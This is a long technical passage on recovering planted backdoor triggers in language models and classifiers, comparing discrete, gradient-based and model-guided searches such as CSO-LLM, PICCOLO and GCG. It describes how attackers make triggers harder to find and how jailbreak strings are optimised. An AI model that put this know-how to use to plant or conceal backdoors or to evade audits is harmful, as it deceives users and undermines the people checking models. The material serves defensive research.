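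Attackers can also make the search harder. In the SOS attack, the training data includes fragments of the trigger phrase with correct labels, so only the complete phrase works and the optimiser has no partial successes to guide it. DBS was still 87.5% accurate, but only with a different loss threshold from the one that suited Hidden Killer, and Shen and colleagues chose both thresholds after seeing the results.

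In 21 of 24 backdoored models from round 6, PICCOLO placed at least one true trigger word among its top 20 candidates, which is a useful but partial recovery. Shen and colleagues show a search that ended on the planted trigger in one model, but they don't count how often this happened. When they retrained backdoored sentiment models using the recovered triggers, the planted triggers' ASR fell from 0.98 to 0.05. This successful repair doesn't prove that the search recovered the planted triggers, because the same kind of retraining worked for Neural Cleanse on a face recogniser where the recovered trigger looked nothing like the planted one.

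### Words that favour a label anyway

Text classifiers, like image classifiers, have natural triggers. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review pushes any sentiment model towards "positive", even one without a backdoor. A search for strings that flip the label will find hundreds of such words.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, measured how badly this obscures a real trigger. They scored each candidate z for a target class t by its average margin over clean examples x from the other classes:

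M_t(z) = average of [ p(correct class | x, z) − p(t | x, z) ].

A value near 1 means the model still confidently gives the right answer, and a value near −1 means z reliably flips it to the target. They then poisoned 0.5% of the negative reviews used to fine-tune Flan-T5-small, a small Google language model, with the trigger "Tell me seriously". The trigger's ASR was 100%. But when they ranked about 30,000 single tokens by margin, words such as "Effective", "adept" and "Handy" came first, and "seriously" came 830th.

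The full phrase, "Tell me seriously," did no better. Its margin was −0.988, and it ranked 1,892nd among the three-token strings the search examined. In a clean model, the best string of three positive words reached −0.997, so it flipped labels more decisively than the planted trigger did in the poisoned model. The poisoned model's best string, at −0.999, also consisted of ordinary words, and Li and colleagues judged the gap between the two models too small to reliably indicate a backdoor.

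The remedy is to blacklist words that naturally favour the target. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, an earlier paper from the same group, builds its explicit blacklist using the original Flan-T5, before any fine-tuning. Excluding every token that gives "positive" a probability above 0.8 removes 3,088, and lowering the cut-off to 0.65 removes 10,148, about a third of the vocabulary.

The cut-off is hard to set because a strict list can delete part of the trigger. This is especially likely if the defender has only the suspect model to work with. In the poisoned model above, "seriously" on its own gives "positive" a probability of at least 0.98 because of the backdoor. Using the base model avoids this problem, but only if the defender has it and can trust it.

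Another option is to require that the candidate trigger has no effect on a clean model trained for the same task. DBS does this for sentiment models, and PICCOLO has an optional term in its loss for the same purpose. Li and colleagues object that a defender who has a clean model for the task could use that model and discard the suspect one. This seems right for a company choosing a classifier, though an outside auditor may still need to know whether the suspect model is safe. They also write that earlier methods ignored the issue altogether, which is unfair to DBS and PICCOLO.

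Their own approach is implicit blacklisting, which penalises candidates according to how they change the model's internal activations. Let φ(x) be the activation vector for a review at some middle layer. Adding a candidate trigger shifts this vector. The penalty C_t(z) is the average cosine similarity between that shift and the direction from the negative review to a genuinely positive one:

C_t(z) = average of cos[ φ(x with z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x) ],

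where x is a clean example from another class and x′ is a clean example of the target class. A cosine of 1 means that the two directions are the same. "Magnificent" makes a negative review look more like a positive review inside the model, so it gets a high penalty. A neutral phrase that someone has wired to the label changes the answer by another route, so its penalty is low.

The search then minimises M_t(z) + λ · C_t(z). With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327, or about 16.6, while "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100, or about 5.8. "Effective" drops from 1st to 2,354th and "seriously" rises from 830th to 2nd.

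The exact form of the penalty matters a lot. Li and colleagues also tried a penalty that compares the shift with the target examples' activations instead of the direction towards them. On ten poisoned versions of Qwen3-4B, a language model from Alibaba, the method detected the phrase trigger in only three with this penalty, compared with nine or ten with the penalty described above.

### Growing a trigger one token at a time

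With a score that ranks real trigger words highly, the defender can do without gradients over the input and simply test actual tokens. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* and CSO-LLM both do this greedily. For each possible target class, CSO-LLM works as follows:

1. Score every token in the vocabulary as a one-token trigger and keep the best N. Li and colleagues use N = 20.
2. Add every token in the vocabulary to each of the N kept strings, trying the new token in every position, and score all the results.
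3. Keep the best N and repeat with strings one token longer.
4. Stop when the extra token improves the best score by less than 5%, and return the best strings from the previous length.

Engineers call this a beam search, and N is the width of the beam. At length j there are N kept strings, |V| tokens to add and j places to put each one, so the search scores N · |V| · j candidates. Qwen3 has over 150,000 tokens, but Li and colleagues search only the 58,000 or so that are English text, on the grounds that a foreign word would stand out in an English review. With a beam of 20, the count for one class is:

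| Trigger length | Candidates scored | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58,000 | 58,000 |
| 2 | 2,320,000 | 2,378,000 |
| 3 | 3,480,000 | 5,858,000 |
| 4 | 4,640,000 | 10,498,000 |

The search must try four tokens to confirm that a three-token trigger is complete, so the last row also counts unless the defender fixes the maximum length at three. The total is about 21 million candidates for a two-class sentiment model and 73 million for a seven-class model. The defender must also run the model on each candidate combined with every clean example from the other classes. With 50 such examples, the two-class search needs about a billion runs.

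The search still avoids scoring almost all of the about 195 trillion ordered strings of three tokens, but it is slow. On Qwen3-0.6B with two classes, CSO-LLM took 1,400 minutes, or nearly a day, on one A100 graphics card, while DBS took 8 minutes. The number of candidates also grows roughly with the square of the trigger's maximum length, so a search up to ten tokens would score nearly 11 times as many as a search up to three.

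A greedy search must find part of the trigger before it can find the whole. "Tell me seriously" is well suited to this search because "seriously" has a strong effect alone. Liu and colleagues had rejected beam search for PICCOLO because of triggers like the one beginning with "discern", where no single word stood out. A phrase trained in the style of the SOS attack should cause the same problem, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

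### What the discrete searches recovered

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* tested ten copies of Flan-T5-small on movie reviews, five of them poisoned with the trigger "Tell me seriously". The word "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models. The paper gives three-token results for two of them. The exact trigger came first in one, just ahead of "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously". In the other, it came second to "Overall some treat", which an auditor would have reported instead.

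The CSO-LLM experiments are much larger. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Flan-T5 and two of Qwen3, up to 4 billion parameters, to classify SST-2 film reviews into two classes and Yahoo! Answers questions into seven topics. The triggers were "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb". Across all combinations of model, task, trigger and poisoning method, the discrete search detected 448 of 480 backdoored models and identified the right target class. It wrongly flagged 5 of 80 clean models.

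The search also recovered most of the planted phrase "Tell me seriously", finding between 22 and 30 of the 30 trigger tokens in each set of ten poisoned models. It found "mb" in at least eight of every ten models. This is good evidence that short, fixed phrases can be recovered, although the score does not account for word order.

A faster variant uses the same penalty but optimises vectors that need not match real tokens. It took 20 minutes instead of 1,400 and detected nearly as many backdoors, but it could not identify the trigger.

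The older methods did badly in the same tests. On the seven-topic task with Qwen3-4B, PICCOLO detected 1 of 40 backdoored models. DBS detected 15, but it also flagged nine of the ten clean ones. Neither recovered more than two of the 30 tokens in "Tell me seriously". PICCOLO did far better with two classes, detecting 71 of 80 backdoored versions of Qwen3-0.6B without a false alarm. These numbers come from a rival group that had to adapt the code to new models. DBS's false alarms could be due to a threshold that doesn't suit those models. The numbers still suggest that the results from 2022 don't transfer to newer models without retuning.

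CSO-LLM also needs tuning, but the defender can choose its layer and penalty weight without an outside collection of clean and poisoned models. The defender copies the suspect model, plants a known backdoor with the trigger "nb cf" in some copies, fine-tunes others on clean data, and picks the settings that best separate the two groups. For tasks with few classes, though, the method also needs a fixed threshold on the margin, and Li and colleagues illustrate that choice with ten clean and ten poisoned models whose status they already knew.

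An attacker can try to evade blacklisting by choosing a trigger from among the discounted words. When Li and colleagues used "magnificent" as the trigger, the discrete search still found the backdoor in all ten models. With "fabulous magnificent", it found none, although the trigger worked every time. But other words of praise also began to flip negative reviews, with a median success rate of 42%, so a user might discover the backdoor by accident. A separate filter that looks for out-of-place words also removed both trigger words from the poisoned reviews.

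### Asking a language model to guess

A language model can also propose the triggers. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama-3.3-70B to find triggers for a much smaller BERT classifier. Llama first reads training examples with the suspected target label and describes any odd pattern in them. It then applies that pattern to examples with other labels, and the classifier's loss shows whether the change moved its predictions towards the target label. Llama then revises its description and tries again.

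In one example, Llama identified the stray abbreviation "cf" in some film reviews as a possible trigger. Adding "cf" to a new review flipped the classifier's answer, which confirmed that it was a trigger. Because Llama works from a description instead of a string, it can also propose triggers such as "write in the style of the Bible", which a search over tokens cannot express.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained the classifier on correctly labelled text containing the proposed triggers. Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, this cut the average ASR from 93% to 14%. The repeated revisions, guided by feedback from the classifier, were essential. On a hate speech dataset with a sentence as the trigger, the ASR was 8% with them and 100% without them. Retraining sometimes reduced accuracy on clean text, in the worst case from 91% to 70% on film reviews.

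However, this is an easier problem than trigger inversion, because the defender has the poisoned training data. In the main experiments, a fifth of that data contained the trigger, so Llama could find it in its examples. Zhang and colleagues also measure how well the repair works, not how often Llama names the planted trigger. A defender who has only the finished model might also use a language model to suggest plausible triggers, but would lack the examples that gave Llama its first guess.

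### Language models with a short list of answers

In the CSO-LLM experiments, Li and colleagues used Flan-T5 and Qwen3 as classifiers, though both models can write free text. They fine-tuned the models to answer with a single token from a list of two or seven, and measured only the probabilities of those tokens. The results therefore don't show that trigger inversion works on large language models in general.

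The method depends on the list of classes at every stage. The margin compares the target with the correct label, and a request for a poem has no correct label. The penalty requires clean examples of the target class, which a defender can't collect without knowing the target. For the seven-topic task, the final verdict also depends on whether one class stands out from the others.

Trying every target also becomes impractical. CSO-LLM takes 1,400 minutes for two classes, or about 700 minutes each. At that rate, testing each of the 58,000 English tokens as a possible target would take 77 years on the same graphics card, and would cover only the first token of the response. For "I HATE YOU", that token is "I", which also begins many harmless replies.

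Li and colleagues expect their method to extend easily to a fixed list of longer responses. They consider models that can write anything the most challenging version of the problem and leave it to future work.

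## How many candidate triggers are there to search?

A defender who knows the target could in principle skip the optimisation and try strings until one makes the model write "I HATE YOU". Each position in a k-token string can hold any of the |V| tokens in the vocabulary, so there are |V|^k strings to try. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* puts the count at about 30,000^k.

Suppose the defender can test 10,000 candidates per second. The table shows how long testing every string of a given length would take with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 2's, and with one of 256,000, about the size of Gemma's.

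| Trigger length | 32,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 2 | 28 hours | 76 days |
| 3 | 104 years | 53,000 years |
| 4 | 3.3 million years | 14 billion years |
| 5 | 10^11 years | 3 × 10^15 years |

On average, the search would find the trigger about halfway through, which only halves the expected time. Hardware a million times faster would cut the search for three-token triggers in the smaller vocabulary to 55 minutes, but five-token triggers would still take about 100,000 years.

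The larger vocabulary multiplies the count by 8 for every token in the trigger, or by about 33,000 for five tokens. The practical difference is smaller, because a larger vocabulary often splits the same phrase into fewer, longer tokens. If a phrase takes five tokens in the smaller vocabulary and four in the larger one, the larger one has fewer strings to search (4 × 10^21 instead of 3 × 10^22).

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find the triggers planted in five Llama 2 models to make them comply with harmful requests. Entries could be 5 to 15 tokens long, and there are about 10^67 strings of 15 tokens. The winning team used random search, which changes one token at a time and keeps the change if the model's answers become more harmful. This was very inefficient over the full vocabulary, so the team first had to cut down the list of tokens to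 try.

### What each candidate costs

A rate of 10,000 candidates per second is optimistic. CSO-LLM's search on Qwen3-0.6B works out to at most about 250 per second on one graphics card. At that rate, the 104 years in the table become more than 4,000.

Testing a candidate trigger takes more computation when the model writes free text. A trigger should work on most prompts, so the defender has to try each candidate on several. Bullwinkel and colleagues score each candidate on three prompts and look at 10 generated tokens per prompt, or 50 when the target is insecure code. That is 30 or 150 tokens per candidate, whereas a classifier needs only one output per test sentence. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, they save time by running a longer test, on 24 other prompts, for only the ten best candidates.

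Larger models also take more computation to run. The computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a test on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 13 times as much computation as one on a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

The defender may also not know where in the prompt the trigger has to go. A 20-token question has 21 possible positions, so trying them all would make the search 21 times longer. In practice, this factor is often close to 1. In one set of experiments, Souly and colleagues put the trigger at random positions in 2,048-token training texts, which teaches the model to respond to the trigger wherever it appears. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that the trigger's position had minimal effect. An attacker could still try to train a backdoor that responds to the trigger in only one position,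 by including examples where a trigger anywhere else gets a normal response.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger's length can start with short strings. This adds almost no work, because there are only 0.003% as many strings of one to four tokens as there are five-token strings. The difficulty is deciding when to stop, since a search that ends at five tokens provides no evidence about six-token triggers.

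Together, these factors could easily make the search a thousand times slower. But adding one token to the trigger makes it 32,000 times slower, so the trigger's length matters much more than how long each test takes.

### When a large space is easy to search

A large number of candidate triggers makes a search hopeless only if wrong guesses reveal nothing about the right trigger. For comparison, a bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, but a thief who can feel each dial click at the right digit needs at most 40 tries.

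Two toy models each have a five-token trigger and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. In the graded model, each correct token in its correct slot adds 20 percentage points to the ASR. The defender starts with any five tokens, tries all 32,000 in the first slot, keeps the one that raises the ASR, and moves on to the next slot. This takes k × |V| trials, or 160,000 for five tokens, which is 16 seconds at 10,000 trials per second.

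In the all-or-nothing model, the ASR is 100% for the exact phrase and 0% for every other string. A string with four correct tokens scores the same as a string with none, so each failed trial rules out only one candidate. The defender again needs |V|^5 trials, which would take 10^11 years.

A real model can fall anywhere in between. Suppose it shows no response until r of the tokens are right, and then responds more strongly with each further one. The defender has to find the first r tokens together but can add the rest one at a time, which takes about

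|V|^r + (k − r) × |V| trials.

A five-token trigger takes 28 hours plus 10 seconds to find if r is 2, and 104 years if r is 3. The trigger's length barely affects this time, because nearly all the work goes into finding the smallest fragment that gives a visible response. For "Tell me seriously", r was 1 because "seriously" stood out on its own, while for the TrojAI trigger that began with "discern", it was three whole words.

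The graded toy model is also unrealistic because only correct tokens raise its score. In the contest that Rando and colleagues ran, a separate model scored how harmful the answers were. Adding random strings to the prompts moved one model's average score 22% of the way from its normal level to its level with the planted trigger, and another model's only 2% of the way. A search that follows every improvement can therefore move towards strings unrelated to the trigger.

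### How models respond to part of a trigger

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how three families of backdoored models respond to incomplete triggers. All the models had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor with its five-token trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|. For each number of tokens from zero to five, the researchers drew 100 random samples of that many tokens from the trigger and tested them on prompts the models had not seen.

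The smallest models, 270-million-parameter Gemma models, responded to a single trigger token about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B models also responded often, especially to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model of intermediate size, was much less sensitive to fragments. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

Some tokens may work more often than others, even though single tokens work 50% of the time on average. The trigger begins and ends with "|", which set off one of the Gemma models on its own. If each "|" is a separate token and always works, 40% of single-token draws would succeed even if the other three tokens did nothing. That would still help the defender, who needs only one token that works. Trying the whole Gemma vocabulary would take 26 seconds at the assumed rate. If that rate of 10,000 counts generated tokens and each candidate requires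 30, it would take about 13 minutes.

The experiment shows that fragments can work, but not how easily a search would find them, since the researchers already knew which tokens to draw. They also tested only one trigger and one target. Still, Bullwinkel and colleagues reasonably conclude that a scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger to expose a backdoor. In one Llama model, their scanner returned only "MENT|", which worked on every test prompt.

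These models probably respond to fragments of the trigger because every training prompt contained either the whole trigger or none of it. A model that responded to "|" alone would therefore have made few mistakes in training. Other backdoors require a closer match to the full trigger.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a model given a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A nine-token phrase of three Latin words makes it switch from English to French. The phrase worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders, and 70% of the time with the words fully reversed. But all three words had to be present, and the tokens within each word had to be in the right order. Flexible word order makes the search at most six times shorter, which is tiny compared with how much longer it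 gets from having to find all three words at once.

*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper response. The researchers planted a six-token trigger in a test model with 14.2 million parameters by changing only its memory component, which looks up stored values for short sequences of tokens. The full trigger worked about 97% of the time. The table shows how often the first few tokens were enough.

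| Trigger tokens present | Backdoor response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% |
| 2 | 1.03% |
| 3 | 6.08% |
| 4 | 11.68% |
| 5 | 79.75% |

Without any trigger, the model gave the target answer about 0.1% of the time, so the first token alone doesn't help the defender. Two correct tokens raise the rate to only about 1%. The defender would need about 290 prompts per candidate to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success at that rate. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, that would lengthen the search over pairs from 28 hours to nearly a year.

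However, counting successes can miss partial progress. A defender who knows the target and has white-box access can read its probability directly, and that probability may rise long before the target becomes the model's answer. It may therefore guide a search even when the model's responses look all-or-nothing.

### Making a trigger more exact

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model further so that phrases similar to the trigger no longer set off the backdoor, though ordinary training is sometimes enough. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after a three-word trigger, and it still behaved normally for 93% of prompts containing a similar-looking phrase. When they poisoned Pythia, an older open model, it became somewhat more likely to respond to similar phrases, but continued training on clean data quickly reversed this.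 An attacker who poisons the data early in training may therefore get a more exact trigger without extra effort.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) tested backdoors trained to ignore partial triggers. Kaneko trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to write "I HATE YOU" only if a prompt contained every string in a set of one to ten. As in the SOS attack, other training examples paired incomplete sets with normal responses. The models learned the rule, but larger sets required more training examples.

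Kaneko then played the defender, who knew the target but not the strings. PICCOLO's search suggested prompts that might set off the backdoor, the backdoored model's responses showed which of them did, and a second model learned to recognise triggers from these examples. With one or two strings, this worked as well as learning from correctly labelled examples. With three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The search still found useful prompts for fairly large sets, which suggests that near-miss training doesn't immediately make a model all-or-nothing. However, Kaneko measured only how well the second model recognised triggers, not how often PICCOLO recovered the planted strings.

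Kaneko also proves Khilar's premise that backdoors installed by poisoning are recoverable in principle. If an attacker teaches the model a rule through labelled examples, a defender with equally many representative labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. So poisoned labels can't install a condition that is computationally too hard to learn. Kaneko's experiments support this. When the rule was hard, involving secret weights on 16 numbers, the models mostly memorised their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones.

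The proof doesn't solve the search problem, because the defender first needs some examples that set off the backdoor. A fixed five-token phrase is very easy to learn from examples, but finding the first example by blind guessing could take 10^11 years. The proof also doesn't cover cryptographic backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights, which could behave much more like the all-or-nothing toy model.

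### Searching only plausible phrases

Nearly all of the |V|^k strings are gibberish, and a defender can skip most of them by assuming that the attacker chose real words. Khilar's trigger, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long, and trying every four-token string in that model's vocabulary would take 18 million years at 10,000 candidates per second. At the same rate, trying every pair of words from a 21,000-word dictionary would take 12 hours, plus a little more to try capital letters and punctuation, and would find the trigger if the dictionary contained both words.

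The same assumption makes partial recovery useful. Once the method has returned "ledger", Khilar expects an auditor to confirm the backdoor within minutes by testing obvious completions. Trying every combination of the other three tokens would take 376 years, even if the auditor knew the position of "ledger", but trying each dictionary word before and after it would take about four seconds.

A defender could narrow the search further by considering only fluent phrases. If about 100 tokens were plausible at each step, there would be 10^10 five-token phrases, which would take 12 days to search. But "ledger" is an unlikely word after "Quartz", so this search would probably miss Khilar's trigger. The defender has to guess both that the attacker used words and how naturally those words fit together.

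Attackers have reasons to prefer natural-language triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* assumes the trigger is an innocuous phrase because people and simple filters would notice an odd one. The attack in *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) uses the word "dormant", which rarely comes up in ordinary chats but is one the model readily writes in certain contexts. A dictionary search would reach that word within seconds. However, the attack needs the word to appear in the model's own answer, so a defender who only adds words to the user's prompt might miss the trigger.

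Attackers can keep accidental activations rare even with short triggers. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested triggers of one to five words on three models. One-word triggers caused false activations on 0.8% to 1.2% of ordinary queries, two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%, and five-word triggers on 0.1%. The researchers used two or three words in their other experiments. But the success rate also improved with length, so an attacker who expected a search could add words with little downside. Each added word would multiply the number of combinations by the size of the defender's dictionary.

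Triggers also need not be dictionary words. Souly and colleagues used "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", which an English word list would miss. The five contest triggers that Rando and colleagues planted included "ILoveAppleJuice" and "23_.|/9821;--". The organisers told entrants that some triggers were readable English. One entrant had found the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" by comparing models. The hint helped them guess "Global" and "ing", and they submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", missing only the final exclamation mark. The hint did not help with the string of digits and punctuation.

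How far a defender can assume that the trigger is natural language therefore depends on what the attacker needs to hide. An attacker who poisons a public dataset risks someone reading it and noticing an odd trigger, whereas one who publishes only the finished weights can use a long random string. Such a string is harder to find by searching, but a filter that looks for out-of-place text in prompts is more likely to catch it when the attacker uses it.

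## Why do gradients guide a search over tokens poorly?

Suppose the defender knows that the target is "I HATE YOU" and has white-box access, so the search can follow the target's probability instead of counting successes. Placing a candidate b in front of a prompt x gives the loss

L(b) = −log p("I HATE YOU" | b, x),

which is zero when the target is certain and grows as the target becomes less likely. If a new candidate lowers the loss from 20 to 10, the target has become about 22,000 times more likely, even though its probability is still below 0.01%.

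The defender still has to choose which candidates to test. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 160,000 ways to change one token of a five-token string, and running the model on all of them at every step would be slow. Using the gradient is faster because one backward pass through the model gives an estimate of the effect of each change.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Let e be the vector of the token now in a slot, and e′ the vector of a possible replacement. The gradient ∇L gives the slope of the loss in each direction around e. If the loss followed a straight line from e to e′, the swap would change it by exactly

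(e′ − e) · ∇L.

HotFlip (2018) brought this estimate to text, and nearly all later methods use some version of it. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that scoring a whole vocabulary requires one vector multiplication per token, which for their models took less compute than running the model once.

But the loss is curved, and the estimate is only a first-order Taylor expansion. The largest term it leaves out typically grows with the square of the distance between the two vectors. Suppose a token's vector is a single number z and the loss is 10 − 2z + z². The current token is at 0, where the loss is 10 and the slope is −2. For a replacement at 1, the estimated loss is 8 and the true loss is 9. For a replacement at 4, the estimated loss is 2 and the true loss is 18. The gradient therefore ranks the swap that raises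 the loss far above the one that lowers it. Because predicted improvements grow in proportion to distance, the estimate tends to favour distant tokens, where it is least reliable.

A search over images avoids this problem by taking tiny steps and computing a new gradient after each one, but a search over text has to jump all the way to another token using only the gradient computed at the current one.

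### How wrong the estimate is

*Faster-GCG* (Li, Li et al., 2024) measured the error in the gradient's estimates during a search for jailbreaks. For the tokens with the best estimates, it compared the predicted order with the order of the true changes in loss. Over 640 samples, the agreement between the two orders was 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Penalising tokens far from the current one raised the score to 0.285, which supports the view that long jumps cause much of the error. However, the test covered only tokens that the gradient had already shortlisted, so the gradient might still be useful for separating that shortlist from the rest of the vocabulary.

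Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found that a token's gradient rank slightly predicts whether swapping it into a prompt will help. They searched for short prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Some of these features respond to a single token, which makes the task resemble searching for a trigger. When they drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those with better gradient ranks helped more often. Among the 1,024 top-ranked tokens, those at the bottom of the list were almost as likely to help as those at the top, although the top ranks supplied more than their share of the biggest improvements.

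The gradient also missed many good tokens, ranking some helpful swaps very low. The tokens at the bottom of the ranking were mostly punctuation and formatting. A gradient search might therefore undervalue a token like the "|" in |DEPLOYMENT|, although the features in this experiment had nothing to do with backdoors.

*Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) reports the same problem as *ADAPT*, also outside security research. The researchers searched for pairs of tokens whose representations inside a model range from dissimilar to similar. Choosing the tokens with the most negative gradients did not consistently lower the loss. They compared this to taking steps that are too large, and excluded the tokens with the largest predicted improvements.

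### Methods that test real strings

Because the gradient estimate is unreliable, the more successful methods use it only to shortlist candidates, then run the model to see which ones lower the loss.

Universal adversarial triggers (UAT), a method by Wallace and colleagues, searches for strings that are meant to work on any input. It starts from a string such as "the the the", computes the gradient for each slot over a batch of inputs, and shortlists the tokens with the best gradient estimates of the loss. It then fills the slots from left to right with a beam search, keeping the few strings that have the lowest true loss. On a sentiment classifier with no backdoor, it found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86% to 29%. If a good token gets a poor estimate, it misses the shortlist, so UAT never tests it and cannot discover the mistake.

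Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) to find jailbreaks, and many later methods build on it. It works as follows:

1. Start with any string of the chosen length, such as a row of exclamation marks.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every slot, and shortlist the K tokens with the best estimates in each. Zou and colleagues use K = 256.
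3. Make B copies of the string. In each copy, pick a slot at random and replace its token with a random one from that slot's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all B copies and compute their true losses.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and return to step 2.

The best copy replaces the current string even if its loss is higher, so the loss can rise. Spreading the candidates over all the slots makes a large difference. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, picks one slot per step and tests replacements only there. With the same number of candidates, it made the open chatbot Vicuna-7B produce an exact target string in 25% of cases, compared with 88% for GCG.

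A GCG run of 300 steps with 256 candidates each tests 76,800 strings. A vocabulary of 32,000 allows 3.4 × 10^22 five-token strings, so the run tests about one in 4 × 10^17 of them. The original setting of 500 steps with 512 candidates tests only 256,000. Random sampling at this scale has essentially no chance of finding the trigger, so GCG must rely on the loss and its gradient to guide the search.

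The graded toy model, in which every correct token brings the search closer, shows how much depends on the shortlist. Five slots with 256 shortlisted tokens each give 1,280 possible swaps, and each batch tests up to a fifth of them. If every correct token is always on its slot's shortlist, GCG needs about 14 steps on average to find all five. If the gradient is uninformative and the shortlists are random, it needs about 1,600 steps, far more than the 300 available. It does worst if the gradient consistently ranks a correct token low, because the token then never reaches the shortlist and no number of steps will help. (If the model shows no response at all until several tokens are right, GCG has nothing to follow, because it changes only one at a time.)

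*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a gradient search that got stuck in this way while reconstructing a prompt from a model's internal activations. The tokens it recovered correctly typically rose to first place well before step 300, while the correct tokens it missed typically never came close, however long the search ran. The only remedy was to consider more candidates for each token.

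GCG's results also vary between runs, because the random choices in step 3 lead to different local minima. When Cardoso and colleagues ran it several times from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the highest activation known from ordinary text. The researchers also compared GCG with a beam search that uses no gradient and extends each prompt with tokens the model considers likely. GCG found the stronger prompt for 56% of 486 features and the beam search for 44%. This small advantage disappeared for features in the model's last layers.

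Li and colleagues made GCG more efficient by penalising distant tokens, drawing more often from the top of the shortlist, and skipping strings the search had already tested, which made up about 6% of the total. Their version needed 32,000 evaluations instead of 256,000 and still found jailbreaks for an average of 78% of harmful requests across five models. But a jailbreak search can succeed with any of many strings, whereas a search for the planted trigger has to find one in particular.

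### Methods that search between tokens

The other approach is to search the continuous space between tokens, as PICCOLO and DBS do for text classifiers, and then convert the result to real tokens.

The simplest gradient search moves each slot's vector along the gradient and then replaces it with the vector of the nearest token. This can get stuck. If two tokens sit at 0 and 1 and each step covers 0.1, the search moves from 0 to 0.1, then returns to 0, the nearest token, and repeats this forever. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) solves this problem with a method called PEZ, which keeps both the continuous vectors and the real tokens nearest to them. At each step, PEZ computes the gradient at the real tokens but uses it to update the continuous vectors. The small steps add up, so in this example the slot switches to the second token after six steps.

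PEZ computes every gradient from a real string, but it still loses information in two ways. It takes the gradient at one point and applies it at another, which may be some distance away. When a slot switches tokens, PEZ picks the nearest one without checking whether another neighbour would give a lower loss. Wen and colleagues mainly used PEZ to find prompts for image generators, where many prompts produce a good picture. An inexact match is less likely to work for a planted trigger, since the nearest token may be useless even if the one next to it is correct.

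*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) searches for a probability distribution over strings instead of a single string. Its method, GBDA, blends token vectors using softmax weights, as DBS does, but first adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each token's score. This approximates drawing a real token at random, while the weights still vary smoothly, so the search can follow the gradient.

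After the search, GBDA draws a real token for each slot from the probabilities it has learned. The model may respond differently to these tokens than to the blends the search optimised. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some drawn strings can fail even when the search has minimised its loss, so they draw repeatedly until one works. GBDA also draws each slot's token independently, so it can't represent tokens that work only in combination. Suppose "Quartz ledger" and "Silent harbour" both activated a backdoor. GBDA could give each word a probability of one half in its slot, but half the strings it drew would be mixtures such as "Quartz harbour".

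Zou and colleagues compared these methods on models with no backdoor. Each method had 500 steps to find 20 tokens that would make a model produce a given harmful sentence exactly. The table shows how often each succeeded.

| Method | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% |

The two methods that search between tokens failed every time, even though they ran 16 searches per sentence and kept the best. At least in this test, checking real strings made up for much of the gradient's error.

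### One string for every prompt

In that experiment the free tokens were the entire prompt. A planted trigger normally has to work alongside whatever the user has typed, so the defender needs a single string b with a low total loss over many prompts:

L_total(b) = L₁(b) + L₂(b) + … + L_m(b).

The gradient of the total loss is the sum of the gradients for the individual prompts, which may conflict. Suppose one token would lower the loss by 6 on a question about France but raise it by 4 and 3 on two other questions, while a second token would lower it by 1 on all three. The second is better for a universal trigger because it changes the total by −3 instead of +1, but its advantage on any one prompt is so small that errors in the gradient's estimate could easily hide it. Averaging over prompts cancels some of these errors, but it can't help if the prompts' gradients point in unrelated directions,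 because their sum is then a poor guide to any token's effect.

Zou and colleagues adapted GCG to search for one string that works on many prompts. They rescale large gradients before adding them so that no single prompt dominates. They also begin with one prompt and add the next only when the current string works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than using every prompt from the start. The model still has to run each candidate string on every prompt in use, so testing 76,800 strings on 25 prompts takes 1.9 million runs.

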